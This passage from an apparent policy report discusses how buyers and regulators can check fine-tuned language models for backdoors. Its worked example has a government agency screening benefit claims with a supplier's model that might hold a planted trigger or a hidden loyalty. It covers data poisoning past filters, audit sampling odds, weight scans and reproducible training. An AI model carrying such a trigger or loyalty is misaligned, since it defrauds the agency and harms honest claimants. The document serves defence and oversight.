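Shen and colleagues acknowledge that full access to training data can conflict with a developer's business interests. They see two options, either demanding more disclosure or developing techniques that can verify a claim while revealing less. Committed records and proofs of training are examples of such techniques, and they would resolve much of the concern about secrecy.

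Security is also a reason to keep some information secret. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can create poisoned data that gets through. A regulator should be able to examine the filters, but requiring developers to publish them would make data poisoning easier.

Small developers complain instead that a security team costs about the same whether a company has one customer or a thousand. The FRONTIER Act's requirements depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). This is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which come mainly from the largest models, but it works less well for backdoors, because a five-person company may supply a model used to decide who gets a loan.

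Regulators could require a signed file, an outside seed and a log of the data from everyone, since these cost little. More expensive measures, such as full training records and independent audits, could depend on how the customer will use the model. A volunteer who publishes a small model would have little to do, and an agency that wanted to use it for something important would have to pay for the extra checks. Open-source projects may find some of this easier than companies, since they can publish their records as they go. But if their contributors are anonymous, separation of duties offers little protection, because two accounts may belong to one person.

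### Buying a model to screen benefit claims

Suppose a government agency receives a million benefit claims a year and wants a model to pick out those it can pay immediately, leaving caseworkers to examine the rest. A supplier offers to fine-tune an open-weight language model on the agency's past decisions. The agency fears that someone might sell a way to get false claims paid, or that a planted rule might send honest claims from one group into the slower queue for caseworkers.

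The agency should first ask whether a short list of scoring rules would work almost as well as the language model. Its staff could read such a list and would then only need to check that the computer applied it correctly. Suppose the rules turn out to be much less accurate, so the agency still wants the model.

Next, the agency should limit the model's role, because limits work whatever the weights contain. The model could approve payments of up to $1,000 but never refuse a claim. Forms could use fixed choices instead of free text where possible, to leave less room for a trigger. Caseworkers would re-examine a random 2% of approved claims without knowing what the model had decided. If they recognized half of the false claims they saw, each false claim would have a 1% chance of being caught. A fraudster with a working key could then expect to submit about 100 claims, worth up to $100,000,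 before the first one was caught. The agency can reduce that figure by sampling more claims. Including some claims from the slow queue in the sample would help it notice if the model was delaying one group without good reason. Small frauds and subtle delays could still escape notice.

The third request is for a signed model file that the agency can run on its own computers with fixed settings. The supplier then can't change the model remotely, and the agency knows that it is testing the model it will use. But a backdoor already in the file would still work.

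The agency should then test the model on past claims it never gave the supplier. If the model wrongly approves 200 of 10,000 claims that caseworkers had rejected, the agency learns that the model will approve about 2% of ordinary bad claims, but it learns almost nothing about claims prepared with a key.

A laboratory that the supplier did not choose should scan the weights and report its miss rates. It can also test for particular loyalties. Lamerton and Roger explain that an auditor could try every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation and compare the results with matched controls. Testing 50 beneficiaries in 40 situations, with 20 audits for each combination, would require 40,000 audits. They consider such searches too expensive even for a moderately broad list, so the agency would have to choose which beneficiaries to test, perhaps the supplier's owners and the firms that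 file claims for many people. A clean result would not rule out loyalty to a beneficiary the agency had not thought of, or a kind of backdoor that the scans miss.

Sixth, the agency should ask for evidence about the fine-tuning. Because it supplied the data, it is unusually well placed to check that the supplier used exactly that data. The supplier would commit to its code and settings, the agency would obtain a seed from a public source, and an independent laboratory would repeat the run. If the weights matched, the supplier could not have added secret examples or edited the model afterwards. The remaining suspicion would fall mostly on the original open-weight model, whose pre-training the agency can't check, and on the agency's own staff, who could have altered past decisions before handing them over.

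The contract should cover the remaining risk. The supplier could agree to repay wrongly approved claims above the 2% error rate, whatever the cause, and to report any trigger that it or another customer finds. Its employees should be able to contact the agency's inspector directly. These terms offer little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt or nobody notices the losses.

After all seven steps, the agency still could not certify that the model has no backdoor. It would have a reasonable estimate of what a key holder could steal through small payments, and it might accept that risk. If it later wanted the model to stop people's benefits, caseworkers should keep that decision, because someone could lose their home through a mistake and a repayment clause would not undo that.
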